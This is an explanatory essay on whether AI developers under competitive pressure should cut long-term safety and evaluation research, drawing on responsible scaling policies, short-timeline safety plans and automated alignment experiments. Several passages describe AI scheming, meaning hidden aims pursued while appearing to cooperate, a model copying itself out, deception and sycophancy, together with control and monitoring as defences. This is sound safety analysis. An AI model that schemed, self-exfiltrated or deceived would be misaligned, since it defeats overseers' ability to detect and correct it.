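# Whether organisations under competitive pressure should cut long-term investment in safety and evaluation

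## What counts as long-term investment in safety and evaluation

Firms and states in a long rivalry divide their money and people between work that helps now and work that helps later. Safety work and evaluation each include both kinds. Safety work is research and engineering that lower the chance that a product or system causes serious harm. Evaluation is building and running tests that measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves. When a rival is close, the work that helps later looks easiest to cut, and people who study such rivalries disagree about whether an organisation should cut it.

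Suppose an AI developer has fifty safety researchers and a rival close behind. It releases a new model every four months, and the checks before each release would occupy all fifty. Fifteen of them want to spend two years developing a method for detecting whether a model hides its aims. If the developer agrees, it can let the other thirty-five take almost six months over each release's checks, and ship about four models in two years instead of six, or it can keep to its schedule and do 30 per cent less checking on each model. If it refuses, after two years it has a much stronger model and no better means of examining it. Fifty is a realistic order of size. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a campaign group's account, puts the AI responsibility team that Google was moving out of its research arm DeepMind at ninety people.

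### Terms

A contest is a rivalry in which each side's reward depends on how it does relative to the others, such as a war between two armies or the competition between two developers to sell the best model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes AI development as increasingly "winner-take-all": whoever first reaches a key capability takes a disproportionate share of the reward, and the hurry leaves less time for safety work that takes years to produce results.

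Long-term investment is spending whose benefits take much longer than the organisation's planning cycle to arrive. A new class of warship is a long-term investment for an admiralty that plans by the year. For a developer that plans around releases every four months, a two-year study spans six cycles, and even a one-year study would count as long-term.

Lead time is the delay between deciding to build something and being able to use it. An army that orders a shell factory has to wait before it can fire the first shells, just as a developer that commissions a set of hard problems has to wait before it can run a model on them. The wait can continue after delivery. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, which covers planning, selling, writing and publishing it, and then a year or more before it has an effect.

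The payback period is the time an investment takes to return as much useful output as it used up. It is longer than the lead time. If an air force takes a hundred pilots out of combat to train new ones, it breaks even only when the new pilots have flown as many sorties as their teachers missed. Suppose ten engineers spend three months automating a safety test, and the automation then saves five engineer-months of labour every month. The lead time is three months and the payback period is nine. If the contest ends after six months, the developer will have used thirty engineer-months and saved fifteen.

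A stock consists of finished items held ready for use, such as shells in a depot or completed test sets that no model has yet seen. Capacity is the plant, people and know-how that can produce more of them, such as a munitions works and its trained workers, or a team that can write tests a strong model will fail. Shells are used up when fired, and tests are used up as models improve; some suites no longer contain tasks that the best models find hard. Capacity wears out too. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of industrial firms to model a firm's capability as something that builds slowly and erodes constantly as machines wear and designs go out of date. Building it took a few months for simple processes, such as improving machine yield in a job shop, and several years for complex ones, such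 as product development.

Deferring work postpones it but keeps the people and tools needed to resume it, while pruning ends the work and disperses them. A developer defers when it lends the fifteen researchers to release testing for a quarter, and prunes when it dissolves their group. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

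This section distinguishes two rates, because a budget cut can change one without changing the other. The ending rate is the chance per unit of time that the contest ends, given that it has not ended yet. The catastrophe hazard is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. In a war, for example, the chance that peace comes in a given month has little to do with the chance that an ammunition dump blows up. The economist Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that monthly hazards of 1 per cent add up to a probability of about 11 per cent over a year.

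### Sorting the work

Types of safety and evaluation work differ most in how long they take to become useful and how long they stay useful. The lead times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Work | Lead time | How fast its value decays |
|---|---|---|
| Release testing | Days to weeks | Fast: the result describes one model |
| Monitoring of models in use | Weeks to months | Slowly, if staff retune it for each new model |
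| New test suites | Months to over a year | Fast, once models solve the tasks |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | Years | Findings about one model fade; methods last longer |
| Alignment research (making systems pursue intended goals) | Years | Slowly for general understanding; fast for a fix tied to one model |
| Trained staff | One to several years | Slowly while they practise; at once when they leave |
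| Outside evaluators | Months to agree access; years to build the organisation | Reports age with the model; working relations last |

Competition itself makes these investments lose value faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers move twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use AI systems of any given level before stronger ones replace them. This shortens the useful life of everything in the table that is tied to a particular model, but affects trained researchers and general methods much less.

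Work can also lose value by being done too early. In a 2014 essay published by the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared planners to nearsighted people, who see a danger less clearly the further off it is and so are likelier to spend years on the wrong part of it. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, however, and the penalty over two years must be far smaller. The same essay names kinds of work that benefit from an early start. Training and recruitment keep their value whatever the danger turns out to be, and some research has to be done in stages that cannot run in parallel, however many researchers are hired in the last year.

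Automation changes the lead times again. According to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, expects AI systems to take over red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and evaluations more easily than threat modelling or the kind of interpretability that depends on insight. *You should delay engineering heavy research* advises safety researchers to put off projects that consist mostly of code, because coding is speeding up more than coming up with ideas. This supports deferring some work, but not dissolving the group that would later do it. It also doesn't apply to all work with distant benefits. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that some work aimed at long timelines loses value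 if nobody starts it now.

Outside evaluators are the hardest item to classify, because they work for other organisations and a developer cannot rebuild their capacity by hiring. Even arranging access takes time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit independent evaluators, and the company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Under one of them, Apollo Research is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The evaluators' access is limited at first. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who objects that none of them can read the company's internal messages, and reports OpenAI's reply that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Governments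 also have evaluators, sometimes with small budgets. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff and gone months without a permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### How it differs from ordinary research

Much of the benefit of investing in safety goes to others. A developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better chance of winning, while its rivals and the public bear part of the added danger. Gan calls the part that falls on others, and that a competitor therefore ignores, the hazard externality. In his model, each of three equal developers counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The real gap is probably wider, since the model leaves out losses to anyone other than the developers. Ordinary research also benefits competitors, but a firm can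 patent a better chip and charge for it, whereas it cannot charge rivals or the public for an accident it prevented.

Successful safety work is hard to see because its results are problems that do not happen. "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", by Repenning and Sterman, takes its title from an engineer at a car company who was explaining why his firm promoted people for last-minute rescues and not for prevention. The paper also describes a "grace period", in which a supervisor who skips maintenance gets more output at once and the machines begin to fail only later. Managers then learn the wrong lesson. In a worked example with invented figures, a firm needs six more hours of output per worker each week. The workers find two by cutting breaks and take four from training and improvement. The manager cannot see where the hours came from, credits all six to harder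 work, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. The model is based on firms that made products such as cars and semiconductors, but the developer with fifty researchers would face the same problem. If it cuts the two-year study and nothing goes wrong for a year, it cannot tell from that year whether the study was useless or its absence has not yet mattered.

The benefit may also come mostly at the end of the contest, or after it. A better product earns money from its first sale, but safety knowledge, which is accumulated understanding that lowers the catastrophe hazard of every later system, is most valuable when the most dangerous systems arrive. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of an eighteen-month sprint to systems that outperform top human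 experts. In the same scenario, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard of each later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Both figures come from assumptions and from fitting the model to a forecasting group's judgements, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. Gan points out that knowledge gained early lowers more of the remaining hazard, so the best time to fund safety research is long before the danger peaks.

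His models end with the sprint, on the assumption that the danger ends then too. The danger may continue, because a developer that wins still has to run what it built. Unfinished research can also be useful at that point. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could take up research agendas that humans left unfinished, so partial progress is worth having even where humans alone would need decades more. A reader named Charbel-Raphaël replied that a short wait for advanced AI still makes such work roughly ten times less useful. Both the argument and the estimate are opinions, and the value of the unfinished work depends on whether people can trust the AI systems that would continue it.

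### Three answers

One answer is to cut work that will not produce results before the contest ends. On this view, a side that loses never gets to apply its long-term research and a side that wins can resume it, so people and money should go to whatever helps during the contest.

An organisation can also keep its long-term safety work going. Nobody knows when the competition will end, and an organisation that has let its researchers go may be unable to recover their knowledge when it needs it.

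Others want to slow the competition by agreement, with a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every competitor. They argue that a competitor that slows down alone risks losing its position and leaves most of the danger in place.

The first two camps disagree most plainly about how long the contest will last. If the developer knew that the race would end in eighteen months, it could expect nothing from the two-year study before then. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world within five years, and on those odds a project that needs five years keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. Someone who put the chance at 4 in 5 would expect the project to keep 20 per cent.

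They also differ on whether lost work can be recovered. Cutting does little harm if the fifteen researchers can return to their notes and tools after a few months on release testing, but far more if they have joined the rival, or if the study needed two years of successive steps and only one year remains.

It is also unclear whether safety weakens a company's competitive position at all. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, behaves as if it sometimes does. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in March 2026 that the company had narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, which now lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same article notes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic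 surveillance. A few days of downloads are weak evidence that caution attracts customers, but they do count against the assumption that it always drives them away.

The case for an agreement depends heavily on how much one competitor's restraint achieves. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which a firm that credibly commits to caution causes its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partly, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. If the first result holds, keeping the fifteen researchers on the study produces findings and also makes the rival somewhat more cautious, provided the rival believes the developer will keep them there.

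## The case for cutting work that will not pay off in time

A developer that expects its rival to press on regardless has a reason to drop a two-year study, because the race may end before the researchers finish.

1. Only organisations at the frontier, meaning those with the most advanced systems, shape how the contest turns out.
2. Their people, money and computing power are fixed in the short run, so whatever they give to one project they take from another.
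3. Work that matures after the contest is over cannot affect its result.
4. Work that matures late should therefore give way to work that matures sooner.

Someone who cared only about safety could accept this whole argument, because it concerns when work becomes useful rather than what the work is for. The people whose views come closest to it usually defend one or two of its steps and draw narrower conclusions.

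### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a developer's own case for not falling behind. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment because the danger to society depends on all developers together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without any, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet.

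This argument about pausing could hardly justify cutting safety research, since Anthropic counts the loss of that research among the harms of a pause. The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, published goals that should help safety work survive when it conflicts with immediate commercial priorities. The goals include ambitious "moonshot" research on security, and checks on models' behaviour that draw on interpretability. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched the moonshot projects. The company can revise its goals, so the roadmap protects safety work less than a binding commitment would, but it still plans for investment in long-term safety work rather than cuts.

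Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, explains the practical reasons for it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against state-backed thieves once its models became capable enough, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection that fast without a pause, possibly of years, or something with much the same effect. He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Developers may spend a long time unable to show whether the risk is low or high, and a company that paused during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone to warn others could be right one day.

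*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, points to another reason for the change: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing it would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Staff who run tests under such a rule have a reason to read the results leniently.

The trouble with Anthropic's reasoning is that every competitor can use it at once. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. Suppose three equally advanced developers adopt these conditions and none has contained the risk. None has a clear lead or evidence that its rivals are safe, so none has to delay, even if all three would prefer a slower race. Anthropic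 calls this a collective action problem and recommends that outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments.

Critics also dispute how much of the pressure companies can blame on others. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. A reader replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment a massive change. Karnofsky answers that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. His reply addresses the charge of bad faith better than the objection about three identical developers.

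Some advocates of regulation extend the worry about pauses to everyday safeguards. They argue that safety research without regulation could put a more reckless developer in the lead. If researchers show that an expensive safeguard is necessary but no law requires it, careful laboratories will adopt it and slow down, while careless ones ignore it. Investors will then favour the faster laboratories, whose stronger models also help them build the next generation, and the gap will widen until one of them leads the field. These advocates want more money for policy work, preferably without taking it from research.

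Their argument depends on safeguards being expensive, but costs vary widely. Hobbhahn (2025) suggests in *What's the short timeline plan?* that a developer could run thousands of simple probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, at almost no extra cost. The developer would still have to build good training data and tune the probes to avoid false alarms. A careless laboratory has much less reason to refuse such a safeguard than to refuse one that doubles its costs. The argument is therefore a reason to fund research that makes safeguards cheaper, and some of that research takes years.

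Governments can argue for speed by pointing to a rival state. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch argue that the United States must not fall behind China even briefly. They consider AI an indefinite race, in which position matters throughout and a competitor can always recover lost ground, unlike a definite race such as a marathon, which has a finish line and a permanent winner. They fear that China's leaders might see a brief period of parity as a chance that will soon pass and move against Taiwan. They call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term from Nick Mulder of Cornell. They were writing against a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but they make an exception if fears about humanity's survival become overwhelming.

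If Prasad and Welch are right that the race has no finish line, the case for cutting long-term work is weaker, because there is no point after which a two-year study becomes useless. Their historical evidence also favours long preparation. They write that Germany and Japan fought better than their enemies early in the Second World War but lost to countries with much larger economies, and that American factories could produce so many tanks and aircraft because a large civilian industry already existed. One reader objected that the article describes a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. A Chinese strategist could use the article's reasoning to argue that China must never fall behind the United States.

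Organisations that are not at the frontier can matter too. Karnofsky developed the basic idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, which evaluates AI models but does not build them. Hobbhahn relies heavily on "control", a set of methods for getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is working against its operators. He takes the idea from Redwood Research, which is also outside the big developers. He wants the developers to do a hundred times more of this work on their own best systems, so being at the frontier helps. But a company that falls behind can still publish safety methods that the leading company can use.

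### Whether resources are fixed

Over a few months, a developer's resources are more or less fixed, because new researchers take a year or more to train and computing power cannot be doubled before the next release. The developer can still choose whose work to cut. Suppose the developer with fifty safety researchers employs a thousand technical staff in all. It could lend fifteen engineers to the release checks and leave the two-year study alone. That would take about 1.6 per cent of the other 950 people, and if their output fell in proportion, each four-month release would slip by about two days. Although the engineers would need training and could not take over every check, the study competes with the checks only because the developer has limited the size of its safety team.

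Safety projects compete with one another. Karnofsky says that under its old policy, Anthropic put a lot of effort into a few prominent security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected the many small repairs that would have made it more secure in general. He is also unsure whether preventing users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons was worth all the effort. His general rule is to seek the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". This rule can favour long-term work, because a few researchers on a two-year study may cause the business much less pain than a safeguard that slows every product.

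### Short timelines and quick safety work

The most careful defenders of the claim about timing are safety researchers. Hobbhahn imagines a developer that expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027, will follow his advice, and will accept no more than three months' delay. He forecasts that by 2027 an AI system could replace a top researcher at an AI company. He assumes no major breakthroughs in interpretability or in scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). He sets two minimum requirements. The developer should prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights and prevent the model from copying itself out. It should also be able to detect or stop any "scheming", meaning the pursuit of hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, by the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research.

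His top priorities are measures that he thinks could achieve this with roughly the existing tools. They include keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring what models do, control, security, and evaluations that show whether the other measures work. He also wants a much better understanding of how scheming develops. Hobbhahn gives lower priority to fundamental research in interpretability and oversight. He wants it to continue, but considers it too risky to bet on solving the fundamentals first. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* starts from similar assumptions about an imaginary developer called Magma, which is within a few months of the frontier and expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years.

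These plans depend on a forecast of how much time is left. At the start of January 2025, Hobbhahn published a forecast in which he expected AI to replace top researchers in 2027. Even on that forecast, a two-year study begun that month would have finished in time, in January 2027, but a four-year study would not.

The forecast is also uncertain. Hobbhahn says his timeline is broadly that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Ord reports Kokotajlo's more recent estimates of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 25 years. On those odds, a study that ends in 2028 has about a three in four chance of finishing before such AI arrives.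 Kokotajlo could be wrong in either direction, but a developer that cites forecasters like him as its reason to drop all work that takes longer than two or three years has misread them.

Forecasts also change, and a research programme cannot adjust to every change. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan that depends on every small update is probably too finicky to be worth working on. This is too harsh on Hobbhahn, because a developer does have to choose between three-month and three-year projects. But it is a good reason not to dissolve a team when the median forecast moves by a year.

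Readers who replied to *What's the short timeline plan?* raised other problems. One pointed out that Hobbhahn assumes governments will not react in time, and so leaves out work that might prompt them to, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials. Another wrote that control works only until it fails, and that the plan says too little about how to give models acceptable aims. This second objection identifies the most serious drawback of favouring quick work, because monitoring and control contain a dangerous system, whereas slower research might make the system less dangerous. A third reader thought the plan broadly reasonable but doubted that every top priority was indispensable. In this reader's view, catastrophe would not be very likely if a developer could read its model's reasoning and monitored it well, even with no other form of control. If that's right, a developer could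 move some people from urgent work to slower research without losing much.

Hobbhahn makes an important exception for security. Some of the measures that a developer will need when AI takes over its research may take a few years to build, so the developer has to start early, even if they don't seem urgent yet. If AI is expected to take over research too soon for a four-year study to pay off, that is a reason to start a two-year security project now.

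The claim that late work cannot affect the result also assumes that the result is only who wins. That assumption is reasonable for an artillery shell, which is useless if it arrives after the armistice, but much less so for a method of detecting hidden aims, because the winner still has to run what it built and may be training the next model. The study would be worthless only if the danger ended with the race, or if a catastrophe had happened by then.

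### Which safety work would go

Even someone who accepts all four steps would keep most of the fifty researchers' work. Release testing and monitoring become useful before almost any plausible end to the race. New test suites are a borderline case, because one that takes a year to build would come too late for a race that ends in six months, but without good tests a developer cannot tell whether its monitoring works. Hobbhahn guesses that building those tests is at least as much work as inventing the methods they check.

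The cuts would fall on interpretability research that takes several years, general alignment research, training new researchers, and helping to set up outside evaluators. These are the hardest things to rebuild because they depend mostly on people and their experience, so a developer unsure of its forecast should be much more willing to postpone this work than to cut it.

Nor should quick work get priority just for being quick. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the race will last at least two more years, and that the study will be worthless if it doesn't. The study's expected value is then 60 per cent of its full value. It is still the better use of the fifteen researchers if its full value is more than about 1.7 times the value of the extra release testing they could do. That could easily be true when thirty-five people are already testing, because they presumably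 have the fifteen most useful checks on their list.

### Safety as everyone's job

Elon Musk has argued against separate safety teams on grounds other than time. After the safety staff at his AI company xAI left, he replied to critics that "everyone's job is safety" and described a safety department as a powerless fake that reassures outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* reproduces the exchange.

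Part of this is sensible. A safety team that cannot delay a release or change a design will not prevent much, and the engineers who build a system are often best placed to fix it early. Hobbhahn also criticises companies that build the most capable model they can before starting a "safety phase". He wants testing throughout development and a concern for safety from everyone, from the leadership to the interns.

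However, Musk's examples do not support doing without specialists. thezvi replies that SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance teams, and that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and a safety record that is fine but not the best. The Tesla team is a weak counterexample because such teams mainly protect workers and sites, but the SpaceX teams are a much stronger one because they work on the rockets Musk was praising. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". This is thin evidence, since the source is anonymous and has left, but it describes the opposite of a company where everyone works on safety.

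Anthropic's experience suggests why a shared responsibility needs someone in charge. To make its models harder to trick, the company had to build filters into its products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partners to apply the same rules. Karnofsky recalls that this needed help from people in many departments who had other priorities and their own ideas of what was dangerous. He believes that without a clear company-wide goal and an officer who kept track of it, only some of them would have prioritised the work, and the protection would have been weak.

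Long-term work would suffer most under Musk's arrangement. An engineer with a release due in four months has little reason to begin a two-year study, and no manager would be responsible for asking why nobody had begun one. The loss would also be hard to notice, as was the loss of training hours in Repenning and Sterman's example, which the manager never missed. A company with a safety team can count how many people it has moved off the team, but if every engineer is supposed to spend a few hours a week on safety, those hours can disappear without anyone deciding to cut them.

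Musk has since given outside checks a larger role. In July 2026 he said that rival laboratories should review each other's frontier models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). A laboratory that took part would need staff who could examine a competitor's model, and would have to give them time away from its own releases.

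## The case for keeping long-term safety work going

A laboratory has reason to keep long-term safety work going when a rival is close, because people who can examine a frontier model take years to train and it may not be able to hire them back once it has let them go. Supporters also argue that unfinished research is useful to whoever continues it, even an AI system, and that AI systems cannot yet do all the work of the researchers a developer would lose. These arguments apply even if the race is short.

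### Skills that leave with people

In the 1980s, the United States made a material called Fogbank for the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

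The agency knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and look into a substitute material.

None of this went to plan. The new plant opened about a year late, because its schedule had no slack and the agency and its contractor disagreed about the safety rules. It was also the first new manufacturing facility on the site in 30 years, so the people building it had little recent experience. The pilot plant ran until 2003, when the agency moved the plant's funding to more urgent warhead programmes. Work resumed there in 2004, on a smaller scale than planned, and staff learned that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality of the material. The agency had dropped the substitute early on, because the Navy preferred Fogbank, which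 had a track record in nuclear tests, and because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before.

In March 2007, the agency found problems with its final batches. An urgent effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby and its technicians' skills current.

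Lost knowledge made the programme fragile, but GAO blames the delay on poor management. The new plant started late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, and the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. The loss was also recoverable, and the $69 million was about 3 per cent of the $2.1 billion that the agency estimated for the whole W76 programme in 2004. These facts partly support a developer that wants to cut its two-year study. However, the agency had eight years, and the old warheads stayed in service while it relearned the process. If a safety method were delayed by a year, a developer that releases a model every four months would release three more models without it.

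The pilot plant is the closest parallel to a small research team. It had only a few machines, and the agency stopped paying for it just when its staff could have been learning. A developer that moved twelve of its fifteen researchers to release testing and left three on the study would be keeping the equivalent of a pilot plant. This supports deferring most of the work rather than funding all of it.

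The kind of skill the agency lost is called tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A recipe is explicit knowledge, which one person can write down and another can follow. Knowing from the feel of the dough that it needs more water is tacit, and people usually learn it by working beside someone who has it.

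MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, drawing on the weapons' history and their designers' recollections. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they wrote, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do some reinventing and could not simply copy earlier work. Experts can badly underestimate how much work this takes. In an article for The Independent, the pair recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he expected designing the bomb to be too simple a job. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had not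 taken seriously.

A safety team probably has less to lose in this way than a weapons plant. Most of its work exists as code, data and papers, and researchers who leave one developer often continue the work elsewhere, so the field keeps their expertise. Knowledge of a particular model also goes out of date quickly, whereas the W76 still needed the same Fogbank twenty years later. But files are a poor record of judgement, such as which results to trust or why the team gave up on an approach that looked promising. A safety team can also break up much faster, since Fogbank's makers retired or left over many years, while fifteen researchers could join a rival within a month.

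A new safety team would also find it harder than the weapons agency did to know whether it had recovered the lost skill. The agency could check a batch of Fogbank against a known requirement. A team that rebuilt a method for detecting hidden aims could test it on models deliberately trained to have them, but could not be sure it would work on a model that had developed such aims by itself.

### Handing unfinished research to AI systems

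Suppose the race ends after eighteen months, when AI systems become able to do research, and a two-year safety study is still unfinished. Nesov argued in April 2025 that the work would not be wasted, because people can direct an AI system's research only as well as they understand the problem. If researchers have already defined the problem and made some progress, they can ask for something specific and have a better idea of whether it will be useful. Otherwise, they have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

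The argument works even for someone who is certain that advanced AI will arrive soon. Nesov thinks it matters most for decision theory and agent foundations (the study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them). Interpretability and control are more likely to be useful in the short term, so the case for them depends less on this argument.

The most popular reply to his post came from Nikola Jurkovic, who pointed out that a company's leaders, or the AI systems they defer to, will choose what AI researchers work on. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, the groundwork for it will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic concluded that work meant for handover needs different priorities from work that humans expect to finish. He advised researchers to build credibility, get wide agreement on why their work would help, put themselves in a position to supervise AI researchers,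 and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort. He admitted that some of this advice conflicts, since it may take a working piece of engineering to persuade the leaders.

Another reader, johnswentworth, thought company leaders would hardly matter. He argued that no developer keeps a large lead for long, so outsiders will be able to buy a model nearly as good as the best and use it on any problem they like. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have most of the computing power and will keep much more of it for their own research once AI can do that research. Thane Ruthenis added that developers might stop selling their strongest models, for instance once those models became very useful for cyberwarfare. He wrote that if progress sped up enough, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

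Events have since given Teixeira and Ruthenis some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems as researchers. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research. They used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so outsiders still had a strong model, but not the best one.

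Jurkovic's objection applies less to a developer than to an independent researcher, because a developer decides what its AI systems work on. It could fund the two-year study now and assign AI systems to it later. But leaders who cancel a study because it seems too remote are unlikely to give it much computing power a year later, so someone would have to keep making the case for it inside the company.

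Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines make this kind of work about ten times less useful. He argued that theory takes time away from testing current systems and from governance, and that passing on a wrong theory could entrench a bad idea. He also suspected that researchers who had invested in long-term theory might welcome the argument because it justifies what they already do. His objection about lost time has less force against the developer's study, which is about detecting hidden aims in real models and could produce useful results along the way.

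A reader called Haiku made the more basic objection that the AI expected to finish the research is itself untrustworthy. The developer would be asking a system that might have hidden aims to complete a method for finding them. Another reader suggested that when AI assistance is close, it is most important to produce a way of verifying an approach and information about whether it will eventually work. That seems right, and it is a reason for the fifteen researchers to work first on how they would check an answer. Some evidence also takes time to collect, however skilled the researcher. A reader named avturchin pointed out that research on ageing depends on years of data about slow processes. Similarly, a developer that wants to know how a behaviour changes over five generations of models has to start recording it in the first.

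### Waiting for automated researchers

Another argument for cutting is that if AI systems will soon do the research faster and more cheaply, a developer might as well let its own researchers go and wait. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 can be used to check this argument. Both relied mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines whether AI agents can train bad behaviour out of other models. Chen was on a fellowship at Anthropic and Kirchner works there, so the company had an interest in the result. The study covered ten kinds of failure that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

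For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results, then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor and sent the model to a separate evaluator for scoring. The automated researchers could read one another's results and try again for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the tests.

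The evaluator used three to five tests for each failure. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which lowers the score for uneven results. With two tests, a method that closed 90 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of the other would score 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on either one of the tests would score zero. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test for each failure from the agents.

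The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top methods beat the original models on all ten hidden tests. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they still worked when another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions favoured the agents, because the humans had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Taking the best also inflates the agents' result, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost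 is easier to interpret. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, excluding graphics processors. One human's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

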